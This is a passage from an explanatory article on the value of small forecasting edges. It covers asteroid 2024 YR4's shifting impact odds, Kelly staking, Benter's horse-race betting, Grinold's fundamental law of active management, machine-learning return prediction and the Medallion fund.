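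Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't tell us whose estimate was best. Events with a 40% chance happen quite often.

### Why did the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 rise before it collapsed?

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, in late 2024. Early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Further observations raised the estimate to 3.1%, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*, and then reduced it to almost zero early in 2025.

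The estimated chance of impact can rise and then collapse as measurements improve, even though the asteroid's orbit hasn't changed. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a band 100 times as wide as Earth, with every position equally likely. If Earth lies inside the band, the chance of a hit is 1%. If more observations narrow the band to 32 Earth widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. If further observations narrow the band until it no longer includes Earth, the chance falls to zero.

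Neither change means the earlier estimates were wrong. A calibrated estimate of 1% can have up to about a one-in-three chance of reaching 3.1% at some point, and about 97% of threats that reach 3.1% turn out to be harmless.

Most of the decisions that depended on these numbers required few resources, such as issuing a warning or assigning telescope time. Such steps can be justified at low probabilities, so deciding whether to take them requires fine distinctions among small probabilities. A scale of seven equal categories would have rounded 3.1%, 1% and 0.01% all to 7%.

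Expensive steps could wait, because the possible impact was almost eight years away. Suppose, for illustration, that a mission to deflect the asteroid costs $1 billion and would certainly avert a loss of $100 billion. The mission is then worth its cost if the probability of impact is above 1%, so at 3.1% it appears well worth launching. But if further observations will soon show whether the asteroid will hit, waiting lowers the government's expected cost from $1 billion to $31 million, because there is only a 3.1% chance that it will need the mission. It should launch immediately only if the delay carries more than about a 32% risk of making the mission impossible. Correcting the forecast from 3.1% to 2.8% would not change this decision.

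After astronomers ruled out a collision with Earth, the asteroid could still have hit the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact on the same date rose from 1.7% to 3.8% and then to 4.3%, according to Feller (2026), in *NASA rules out chance of lunar asteroid impact in 2032*. Waiting for more observations was harder this time because, according to NASA (2026), only the James Webb Space Telescope could still see the asteroid from spring 2025 onward. Webb observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026, and on 5 March NASA announced that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface.

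AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives the later published distance as 22,900 kilometres, plus or minus 800. The two figures differ by about the Moon's radius, so the second may be measured from the Moon's centre. The paper itself, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), says that in such cases a reliable impact probability can depend on targeted observations from space. So for an object this faint, extra telescope time can be worth far more than a better calculation from the existing data.

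### Does expected value matter if the choice comes only once?

The government in the dam example spends $30 million, loses $100 million or loses nothing. It never pays the average of $28.5 million. One might object that an average shouldn't guide someone who will choose only once, because it describes what happens over many repetitions.

Expected utility theory rests on consistency conditions that apply to single choices as well as repeated ones. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet these conditions will choose as if she were maximising expected utility, the average of how good each outcome is for her, weighted by its probability. The most disputed condition, independence, requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

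The theory doesn't require her to average money, which answers part of the objection. Suppose the $100 million loss would fall on someone who owns $120 million and values every doubling of her wealth equally. Her threshold is ln(120/90) / ln(120/20), or about 16%, because the loss would nearly ruin her. Evidence that moves the chance from 30% to 27% or 33% is worthless to her, since she would pay for protection either way, but evidence that moves it by the same amount from 16% is valuable. Someone who rejects the independence axiom may give the worst outcome even more weight, which would also move her threshold.

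A deeper doubt is whether unique events have probabilities at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace it to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, and note the reply that every event is unique in some way. The rounding study is evidence against the strongest form of this doubt. Each of its 380 questions resolved only once, yet rounding the forecasts more coarsely made them less accurate. If fine distinctions between unique events had been arbitrary, removing them would not have reduced accuracy.

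In a particular case, though, people may still disagree about the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that such disagreement shouldn't affect an immediate choice. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the decision-maker should act as if the chance were 60%. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people prefer to bet on known odds. Offered an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or one with an unknown mixture, they choose the known urn whether they bet on red or black. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this inconsistent, because it would mean that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn.

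John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes the claim that Obama concluded the odds of bin Laden being in Abbottabad were 50/50. Kay thinks Obama recognised that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama complained that his advisers' probabilities disguised uncertainty. Averaging them would have given him a single figure, but he would still have had to decide how much to trust each adviser.

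That problem can outweigh any small refinement. Suppose one expert tells the government that the chance of losing the dam is 20% and another says 50%. If the government trusts them equally, it should use the average, 35%, and strengthen the dam. If it trusts the first expert more than twice as much as the second, the weighted average falls below 30% and it should not. With equal trust, a three-point correction to either expert's figure moves the average by only 1.5 points and doesn't change the decision, whereas finding out which expert is right would be worth $5 million. The government can't tell from one outcome which expert deserves more trust, so it has to rely on their records on other questions.

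## How fast does a small edge grow when bets are repeated?

Someone who bets repeatedly can stake her winnings again, so her gains and losses compound. John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much to stake in such a series in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them. The teams are evenly matched and he bets at even money, so a winning bet returns twice the stake. If the wire is never wrong, he stakes everything and doubles his wealth each time.

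If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the gambler the highest expected wealth, but a single loss ruins him. When the wire is right 60% of the time, ten all-in bets multiply his expected wealth by about six but leave him with a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

### The Kelly stake

Suppose the gambler wins with probability 1/2 + e and stakes a fraction f of his wealth each time. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. His growth rate, the expected rise in the logarithm of wealth per bet, is

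G = (1/2 + e) ln(1 + f) + (1/2 − e) ln(1 − f).

G is highest at f = 2e, where (1/2 + e)/(1 + f) equals (1/2 − e)/(1 − f). This is the Kelly stake, the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For small edges, G is close to 2ef − f²/2, so at the Kelly stake it is about 2e².

With a 51% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 2% of his wealth, and he typically doubles his wealth in about 3,470 bets. At 55%, he should stake 10%, and his wealth typically doubles in about 138 bets. The 60/40 forecaster, facing a market that says 50% every time, should stake 20% of her wealth on the side she favours. Her wealth then grows by about 2% per bet and doubles in about 35 bets, before costs, if the bets are independent and each is settled before she places the next.

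Few people choose this stake by instinct. Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet at even money on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Winnings were capped at $250. A cautious bettor was very likely to reach the cap, but only 21% of the players did, and 28% went broke. Eighteen of the 61 players bet everything on a single toss.

### Growth as a lead in log score

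Kelly's method works for any number of outcomes and any odds, provided the bookmaker takes no commission. The bettor divides all her wealth among the outcomes in proportion to her own probabilities. If she gave probability q to the outcome that happens and the market's price implied m, her wealth is multiplied by q/m, and its logarithm changes by ln q − ln m. Her average growth rate over many bets is therefore her average log score minus the market's. In the 60/40 example, her log score was −0.673 and the market's was −0.693, and the difference is the 2% growth per bet.

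Kelly found it remarkable that such a gambler ignores the posted odds when placing his bets. With $100 and a 60% forecast, he puts $60 on the event and $40 against it. At even money, the $40 against the event cancels $40 of the $60 on it, leaving a $20 bet on the event, the same 20% as before.

The identity also holds for a badly calibrated bettor who acts on her own probabilities. If her log score is worse than the market's, her wealth shrinks at a rate equal to the difference.

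For small edges there is a simple conversion from the Brier score. Let p be the correct probability and m the price. The bettor's growth rate is p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)), and expanding the logarithms for p close to m gives

G ≈ (p − m)² / (2m(1 − m)).

The average of (p − m)² is the accuracy gain in Brier score, so growth per bet is roughly that gain divided by 2m(1 − m). At a price of 50%, the divisor is 0.5, so a gain of 0.01 gives growth of about 2% per bet. At a price of 5%, the divisor is 0.095. A one-point edge improves the Brier score by 0.0001 at either price, but at 5% it gives growth of about 0.1% per bet, five times as much as at 50%, because one cent is a large share of a five-cent contract. The approximation fails when the edge is large compared with the price. If the price is 5% and the correct probability is 15%, the approximation gives growth of 10.5%, but the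 exact figure is 7%.

Expected profit per dollar staked is a poor guide to growth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes five bets that each return an average profit of 14% of the stake. At even money, with a 57% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 14% of wealth and growth is almost 1% per bet. At odds of 5 to 1, with a 19% chance, the stake is 2.8% and growth is only 0.2%. Lotteries are the extreme case. A player who chose unpopular numbers could at one time expect a profit of 82.7% on each ticket, but nearly all of it came from a tiny chance of winning the biggest prizes. The Kelly stake was 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth, and the player would have needed millions of years to have a high probability of a large gain.

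### Why is the first point of edge worth so little?

A Kelly bettor is a flexible user in De Lara and Gossner's sense, because she adjusts her stake to her forecast. If her edge halves, she earns half as much per dollar staked and stakes half as many dollars, so her growth falls to a quarter.

At even money, raising a win rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.02% of growth per bet. Raising it from 55% to 56% adds 0.22%, eleven times as much, because the bettor earns more on stakes that are already large. The bettor's Brier score also improves eleven times as much, by 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, so each unit of Brier improvement adds the same growth at either win rate.

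This advantage depends on the expert's win rate rising. Suppose she already wins 55% of her bets, and new evidence moves her chance of winning each bet up to 56% or down to 54%, equally often. She still wins 55% on average, and varying her stake adds only 0.02 percentage points to her growth per bet. Someone with no edge would gain the same amount by raising their win rate from 50% to 51%.

When stakes are fixed, average profit is instead proportional to the edge. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. At even money, each point of edge adds two cents a week to his average profit, so a ten-point edge earns him 20 cents.

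### What does it cost to misjudge an edge?

A bettor who stakes twice the Kelly amount has roughly zero growth, because the two terms in the approximation G ≈ 2ef − f²/2 are equal when f = 4e. If she has a one-point edge but believes it is two points, she stakes 4% of her wealth instead of 2%, and after thousands of bets she typically has what she started with, even though each bet favors her. If she believes it is three points, she loses half her wealth about every 1,150 bets, despite being right about which side to back.

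Underestimating does much less harm. Someone who stakes half the Kelly amount still gets three quarters of the maximum growth.

Small edges are hard to measure. A bettor who wins 51% of the time needs about 9,600 bets, or 26 years at one bet a day, before her record differs from 50% at the usual 95% level. That would show only that she has some edge. Her 2% stake makes money only if her true win rate is above 50.5%, and confirming this would take about 38,400 bets.

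Larger edges can be detected much sooner. The 60/40 forecaster needs only about 100 bets to show that she wins more than half of them. She needs about 400, as calculated earlier, to show that her stated probabilities are more accurate than the market's, because that is true only if she wins more than 55% of her bets.

### Fractional Kelly staking

Many professional bettors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often half. Half Kelly gives up a quarter of the growth and halves the size of the swings. It also protects against overconfidence. A half-Kelly bettor who thinks her edge is twice its true size makes the stake that maximizes growth, and her growth doesn't fall to zero until she overestimates the edge fourfold.

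Full and half Kelly differ most in their drawdowns, the falls in wealth along the way. In a long series of small bets with a correctly estimated edge, the chance that a bettor's wealth at some point drops to a fraction x of its starting level is about x at full Kelly and about x cubed at half Kelly. The chance of being down by half at some point is therefore about 50% at full Kelly and 12.5% at half Kelly, and the chance of being down by nine tenths is about 10% compared with 0.1%.

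Ziemba reports 1,000 runs of a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 successive bets, each drawn from the five with a 14% average profit.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Lowest | $18 | $145 |
| Highest | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

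The median for full Kelly is close to the $17,000 that the log-score identity predicts. The worst run lost 98% of the money despite 700 favourable bets. These bettors also knew the exact probabilities, an advantage that real bettors lack.

The Kelly stake can be nearly all of a bettor's wealth when a bet looks almost safe. Ziemba describes an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an estimated 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of total loss. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, but Pabrai put in 10%. He had other investments to make, and the probabilities were guesses.

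### How did William Benter beat the public odds?

William Benter, who bet on horse races in Hong Kong from the mid-1980s, saw that a computer model of the races could serve as Kelly's private wire. The model's probabilities would need to be only slightly more accurate than those implied by the public odds, which depend on how much people have bet on each horse.

He built on the multinomial logit model, which adds up a horse's measured characteristics into a score. The horse's chance of winning is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole field. *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* (1986) fitted such a model to 200 races, using facts about horses and jockeys, and tested betting strategies on races left out of the fitting. Small bets that avoided long shots looked promising.

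Benter's version lost money at first, and by the summer of 1986, the end of his first Hong Kong season, he and his partner Alan Woods were down $120,000. His own odds later became profitable, but he made far more once he started from the public odds and used his model to refine them. He considered this his most important innovation. *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 1994) describes the method, which uses a second logit calculation to combine the model's probabilities with the public's.

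Combining the model's forecast with the public's also guards against overbetting. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance where the public gives 50%, and each reflects information the other lacks, so that the correct figure is 55%. A bettor who relies on the model alone stakes 20% of his wealth, twice the Kelly amount, and gets no growth. If he uses the combined figure, he stakes 10% and his wealth grows by 0.5% per bet. The model can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the public, as long as it contains information that the odds don't.

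Public odds of 5 to 1 on a horse imply a 16.7% chance of winning. A bettor who correctly puts the chance at 20% has an edge of about three percentage points. His Kelly stake is 4% of his wealth, which grows by an average of almost 0.4% per bet before the track's commission. At that rate, it would double in about 180 bets.

Benter reported significant profits over five years of real betting, and took this as evidence that racetrack odds are inefficient. By his account, he won about $3 million in the 1990–91 season. Gamblers who failed with similar models had less reason to publish. Still, five years of bets are much better evidence than a simulation, because he had to estimate the probabilities himself and pay the track's commission.

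### Samuelson's objection

Kelly showed that his gambler will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it tells people how to bet. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big Though Years*, first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011) grants that someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat him over enough plays, but he would still rather act on his own taste for risk.

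In letters to Ziemba he illustrated the point with three investors. Each period, they can hold cash or a stock that is equally likely to turn each dollar into $4 or 25 cents. Dick's utility is the logarithm of his wealth, and he keeps half his money in the stock. Harriet's utility is −1/wealth, so she would refuse an even chance of losing half her money no matter how much she could win. She keeps 2/9 of her money in the stock. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, and he keeps all his money in the stock. Dick's wealth typically grows by 25% a period and Harriet's by 18%, while Tom's doesn't grow at all.

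Harriet would be no better off with Dick's portfolio than with cash alone, judged by her own utility. Copying him is as bad for her as making her best choice but giving up 10% of her wealth every period. With more periods, Dick is more certain to end up richer, but copying him becomes even worse for Harriet because the rare sequences in which he does badly matter so much to her.

Ziemba concedes Samuelson's theoretical point that maximising expected log wealth maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, but says supporters of Kelly betting never claimed otherwise. He defends it on practical grounds, arguing that half Kelly approximates what Harriet wants and that successful investors have used such strategies. He says Warren Buffett and George Soros bet as if they were full-Kelly investors, but he infers this from their concentrated portfolios and admits there is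 no direct proof.

Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, defended the Kelly rule differently, arguing that it is the best rule over a long enough series of bets if people care about their growth rate and not about final wealth as such. He also argued that a cautious investor should never stake more than the Kelly amount, because a larger stake brings bigger swings and no faster growth. That advice suits Harriet and Dick, but Tom would reject it, since he will accept a poor typical result for a small chance of a fortune.

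*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) tries to do without utility. When bets multiply wealth, the expected change in the logarithm of wealth equals the growth rate that one person experiences over time, so bettors can maximise it whatever their taste for risk. But this still assumes that the bettor's goal is long-run growth. Harriet will retire after a limited number of periods, and she may care more about avoiding poverty at that point than about her growth rate over an endless series.

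People's attitude to risk seems to depend on the kind of bet. In the experiment *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), players behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and linear utility when gambles added or subtracted fixed sums. This is evidence of how these players chose, so it doesn't answer Samuelson's objection, which is about how people with other tastes ought to choose.

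Kelly anticipated part of the objection. He wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He based his rule on the fact that logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) extends Paul Samuelson's side of the argument. It considers an investor who chooses a portfolio once and keeps it for a very long time. If her utility is a power of wealth, as Tom's and Harriet's are, she should choose the Kelly portfolio for distorted probabilities. In Paul Samuelson's example, Harriet invests as Dick would if he thought the stock rose one time in three, and Tom as Dick would if he thought it rose four times in five.

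An investor like this would not give up any of her long-run growth rate to learn how often the stock will rise. Her expected utility depends almost entirely on one unlikely frequency, and she has already chosen the best portfolio for it. The forecast covers only the number of good and bad periods. Kelly's gambler learns from a private wire which bets to make, and Harriet would gladly pay for that information, since she could buy the stock before it rises and hold cash before it falls.

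## How far do many weak predictions add up?

A fund that follows thousands of stocks can hold hundreds of small positions at once, each based on a forecast only slightly better than a coin toss, and rely on good and bad luck to cancel out. How well this works depends on how many of the forecasts are independent of one another.

### The fundamental law of active management

Investors often judge a fund by its information ratio, which is its yearly return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold showed that, roughly,

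information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth.

Grinold's fundamental law of active management is that an investor's information ratio roughly equals the information coefficient times the square root of breadth. The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess return. The information coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes across many investments, and breadth is the number of independent forecasts acted on in a year. CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, still teaches the law.

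The law can be derived for even-money bets. Someone who wins with probability 1/2 + e and stakes $1 on each of N bets expects a profit of 2eN dollars. The standard deviation of a single bet is about $1. If the bets are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total is about √N dollars and the ratio of profit to risk is about 2e√N. If forecasts and outcomes are both coded as +1 or −1, and the bettor backs each side equally often, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 2e, so the ratio is about the correlation times √N.

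A 51% hit rate therefore means an information coefficient of 0.02. With 2,500 independent bets a year, the bettor expects to make $50 with a standard deviation of $50, so her information ratio is 1. She should make a profit in about 84% of years. *The Future of Investment Management* (CFA Institute Research Foundation, 2018), by Grinold's co-author Ronald Kahn, puts a ratio of 1 at the 90th percentile of fund managers before expenses, and the median at zero.

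Kahn illustrates the law with roulette. When players bet on even numbers, an American casino wins 52.6% of the time. If they staked $2.5 million on a single spin, the casino would have a 47.4% chance of losing that amount, and its ratio would be 0.05. If they staked $25 on each of 100,000 spins, the casino's expected profit would still be about 5% of the money staked, but the standard deviation would fall from almost 100% to 0.32%, so the ratio would rise to about 16.

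The law also agrees with Kelly's growth rate. An investor whose wealth has a yearly standard deviation of s grows at about (information ratio × s) − s²/2. Growth peaks at half the squared information ratio, when s equals the ratio. For a ratio of 1 that is 0.5 a year, the same as 2,500 bets that each add 0.0002. But this growth requires a standard deviation of 100% a year. At a more usual 10%, an investor with the same forecasts earns about 10% a year above the benchmark.

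When the consensus is 50%, a forecaster's squared information coefficient equals her accuracy gain divided by 0.25, the consensus's Brier score. The 60/40 forecaster has a coefficient of 0.2, so she needs 25 independent bets a year for an information ratio of 1. Halving the coefficient lowers the ratio as much as losing three quarters of the bets.

Hit rates understate an investor's skill in the stock market, where returns vary in size, because she can bet more on her stronger forecasts and is right more often about large moves than small ones. If returns and forecast errors are normally distributed, the hit rate is about 1/2 + IC/π, where IC is the information coefficient. A 51% hit rate then means a coefficient of 0.031, and about 1,000 independent forecasts a year would give a ratio of 1. Kahn calls a coefficient of 0.05 good and 0.10 great, which correspond to hit rates of only 51.6%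 and 53.2%.

Breadth is harder to measure than skill. A fund that holds 300 stocks and receives new information on 12 of them each week makes 12 × 52 = 624 forecasts a year. Checking all 300 every day without learning anything new adds no breadth.

### What happens when the bets are correlated?

Suppose every pair of the N bets has a correlation of r. The variance of the total profit is now N + N(N − 1)r, because the covariances between the bets add to their separate variances. The expected profit is unchanged, so the ratio is the same as for

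N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent bets. A technical appendix from CFA Institute defines breadth for any pattern of correlations as the sum of the elements of the inverse correlation matrix, which gives this expression when all the correlations equal r.

With a correlation of r = 0.01 between bets, the 2,500 bets count as only about 96. The ratio falls from 1 to about 0.2, and the highest possible growth rate falls from 0.5 a year to about 0.02. Adding more bets hardly helps, because the effective breadth can never exceed 1/r, which is 100. A correlation of 0.01 is very hard to detect in any one pair of bets, since the result of one explains only 0.01% of the variation in the other.

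An investor who places all these bets together and overlooks the correlation takes about five times the risk she calculated. If she stakes the Kelly amount for independent bets, she stakes about 26 times the right amount, far beyond the point where her wealth starts to shrink.

How far weak predictions add up depends on the correlation between the profits on the bets, which can be very different from the correlation between the stocks. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, criticises practitioners who use the number of stocks as the breadth, and derives a formula that accounts for the correlations and the forecasts. Suppose a fund covers 500 equally volatile stocks, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. If the fund forecasts the same rise for all of them, the formula gives a breadth of only 3.3. If it expects half to beat the average and half to fall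 short of it by the same amount, the breadth is about 714, more than the number of stocks. The fund can then buy the first half and bet against the second, which cancels the movements they have in common and leaves less noise.

### When forecasting skill varies over time

Hedging against market movements doesn't protect a fund from the failure of its own method. If all its forecasts assume that cheap stocks do better than expensive ones, the forecasts will tend to go wrong together in a year when expensive stocks do better.

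Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, measured the information coefficient separately for each quarter, across all the stocks a strategy covered. A strategy makes money in quarters when the coefficient is positive and loses when it is negative. They conclude that the information ratio is approximately

average information coefficient / standard deviation of the information coefficient.

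Researchers tested 60 widely used stock-picking strategies on up to 3,000 US companies from 1987 to 2003. They built each portfolio to have a risk of 5% a year according to a standard risk model, but the actual risk averaged 7.7% and ranged from 5.0% to 13.1%. One strategy favoured companies with high expected earnings relative to their stock price. Grinold's formula, applied to its average coefficient and the number of stocks, gives an information ratio of about 0.70, but the strategy achieved 0.38. Another strategy, which compared gross profit with the value of the whole business, achieved 0.90, compared with about 1.26 from the formula. Because these were simulations on past data, they are better evidence of how the formula overstates a strategy's ratio than of what an investor would have earned.

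Part of the variation that Qian and Hua measured is luck, which shrinks as the number of stocks grows. Ding and Martin (2017), in *The fundamental law of active management*, treat it separately from real changes in skill. Their formula, which Menchero gives in an equivalent form, is

information ratio = IC / √(σ² + (1 − IC²)/N),

where IC is now the average coefficient and σ is the standard deviation of its true value from one period to the next. As N grows, the second term under the root disappears, and the ratio approaches a maximum of IC/σ. No number of extra stocks can raise it further.

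This is almost exactly the formula for correlated bets. Bets made in the same period share its good or bad conditions, which gives them a correlation of σ², so a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a σ of 0.1. A bettor who wins 51% of the time on average would then have an underlying hit rate of about 46% in a typical bad year and 56% in a typical good one. Her ratio can't exceed 0.2, however many bets she makes each year. If her skill changed independently every month instead, good and bad months would partly cancel out within the year, and the maximum would be about 0.7.

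A fund can therefore gain more by adding a second method that fails at different times than by applying the first method to another thousand stocks.

### How constraints waste good forecasts

Many funds can't hold the positions their forecasts imply. *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management* (Clarke, de Silva and Thorley, 2002) accounts for this by multiplying the information ratio by a transfer coefficient. The coefficient is the correlation, after adjusting for risk, between the positions a fund takes and those it would take without constraints, so it is 1 for an unconstrained fund.

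A common constraint is a ban on short selling, the practice of selling borrowed stock to bet that its price will fall. Suppose a fund under this ban expects a terrible year for a company that makes up 0.1% of its benchmark. The fund can leave the company out, but this is a tiny bet however confident the fund is. The ban also limits bets on good companies, because the fund can hold more than the benchmark weight of one stock only if it holds less of another.

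Transfer coefficients usually range from 0.3 to 0.8, according to Clarke and colleagues. At 0.3, the success of the forecasts explains only 9% of the variation in the fund's performance (0.3²), and the rest is noise from the constraints. A skilled forecaster running such a fund will often have bad years even when her forecasts are good. Simplifying the portfolio does less damage. An unconstrained fund that puts the same amount on every forecast, regardless of its strength, still has a transfer coefficient of about 0.8.

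CFA Institute Research Foundation compares four hypothetical managers:

| Manager | Information coefficient | Forecasts a year | Transfer coefficient | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock picker | 0.05 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Stock-market timer | 0.10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Switcher between stocks, bonds and cash | 0.10 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Global fund trading 25 asset classes | 0.08 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

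The market timer forecasts twice as well as the stock picker but has less than a sixth of her information ratio, because the timer makes so few forecasts. The stock picker's advantage depends on her 2,000 forecasts being independent. If their profits had a correlation of 0.01 with each other, her ratio would fall to about 0.17, the same as the ratio of the manager who makes only 12 forecasts.

Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Equity Optimization Issues IV*, accept the law's mathematics but object that investment firms use it to justify covering too many stocks and rebalancing too often. A manager who adds stocks she knows little about may lower her average skill. If the 51% bettor adds 2,500 bets with no edge to her 2,500 good ones and stakes the same on each, her ratio falls from 1 to 0.7. Frequent trading also costs money, and *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) finds that including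 this cost in the formula always lowers the ratio.

### How much explained variance is enough?

Researchers who forecast stock returns usually report R², the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains. For monthly returns, it is typically below 1%. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, argue that investors should judge the size of an R² by comparing it with the square of the market's Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

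Suppose an investor wants a high average return and a low variance. Without a forecast, she keeps a fixed share of her wealth in the stock market, and her average return above the safe rate is S²/γ, where S is the market's Sharpe ratio and γ measures how much she dislikes risk. If a forecast lets her hold more stocks when their expected return is high and fewer when it is low, this excess return rises to about (S² + R²)/γ, a proportional increase of about R²/S².

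Campbell and Thompson forecast US stock returns from the ratio of companies' ten-year average earnings to stock prices. The forecast had an R² of 0.43% when tested on returns that they hadn't used to fit it. Stocks had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 between 1871 and 2005, and its square is 1.2%. The R² is about 36% of that square, so using the forecast raises an investor's average return by about 36%. If her risk aversion, γ, is 3, she earns an extra 1.7% a year, though partly because she takes more risk.

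They reached this figure by ruling out forecasts that made no economic sense, such as a negative expected return on stocks. They were replying to the economists Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch, who had found that forecasts of stock returns were nearly always less accurate than predicting the historical average. Even with these restrictions, the forecasts' advantage was smallest in the most recent period, from 1980 to 2005.

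An R² of 0.43% means an information coefficient of about 0.066. Under the fundamental law, an investor who uses such a forecast 12 times a year gets an information ratio of about 0.23. This is small, but the stock market's yearly Sharpe ratio was only 0.37.

Even a small R² is valuable, and a monthly R² of 10% would multiply the investor's average return more than tenfold. Campbell and Thompson therefore think that anyone who finds such a forecast should suspect the pattern is spurious.

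### What did machine learning add?

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) tested whether machine learning could predict the monthly returns of individual US stocks from more than 900 variables. Mirova's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, an asset manager's summary of their work, reports that an ordinary linear model using all the variables had an R² below zero on new data. Simplified linear models reached an R² of about 0.26%, and methods that allow for interactions between variables, including neural networks, reached 0.33% to 0.40%.

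Gu and his co-authors then simulated a portfolio that bought the 10% of stocks with the highest returns forecast by a neural network and bet against the 10% with the lowest. It had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35, more than twice that of a leading strategy from earlier research. An investor who used the forecasts to time the US stock market would have had a ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for one who held the market throughout.

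The portfolio result also suggests that the forecasts were far from independent. An R² of 0.40% means a coefficient of about 0.063. If an investor made independent forecasts of this quality for 3,000 stocks every month, her ratio would be about 12. The reported ratio of 1.35 corresponds to about 460 independent forecasts a year instead of 36,000. The comparison is rough because the portfolio ignored the middle 80% of stocks and held mostly large companies, so its transfer coefficient was well below 1.

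A simulation like this can overstate what investors could have earned at the time. Many of the variables came from academic studies that appeared during or after the test period, and researchers tend to publish the variables that worked. Kahn points out that someone who tests 20 worthless strategies has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual test of statistical significance. Checking a strategy against new data is slow, because one with a true information ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years before its average return is two standard errors above zero.

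In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), Stefan Nagel disputes a related claim by Bryan Kelly (who co-wrote the 2020 study), Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou. They had found that models with thousands of parameters could time the stock market profitably after training on only 12 months of data. Nagel shows that such a model's forecasts are close to an average of the past year's returns, weighted toward recent months. He concludes that the model had learned little from its many variables and did well because a simple trend-following rule happened to work in that period. His criticism concerns market timing from very short samples, so it doesn't refute the stock-picking results.

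### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund that Renaissance Technologies runs for its own staff, is the most famous example of small edges adding up. Most of what outsiders know about its results comes from Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Zuckerman reports that Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, told a friend that it was right 50.75% of the time. The remark is second-hand and doesn't specify what counts as one trade or whether winning trades earned more than losing ones lost.

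The 50.75% hit rate is at least plausible. At even money, it means an information coefficient of 0.015, so an information ratio of 3 would take 40,000 independent bets a year. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the firm's taxes in 2014 found that the firm made tens of millions of trades a year, so fewer than one in 500 of them would have to be independent.

Medallion's leverage is better documented, because the subcommittee had records from the firm and its banks. It reported that contracts with Deutsche Bank and Barclays allowed leverage of up to 20 to 1. Borrowing can turn a small, steady profit into a large return, though it doesn't improve the information ratio. At ten times leverage, for example, a fund that earns 6.6% a year on its positions returns 66% on its own money, before interest.

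According to Zuckerman, Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after fees. Renaissance doesn't publish the fund's accounts, so outsiders can't fully check these figures. The returns are also a poor guide to what a 50.75% hit rate usually earns, because Medallion is famous for having done better than thousands of other funds.

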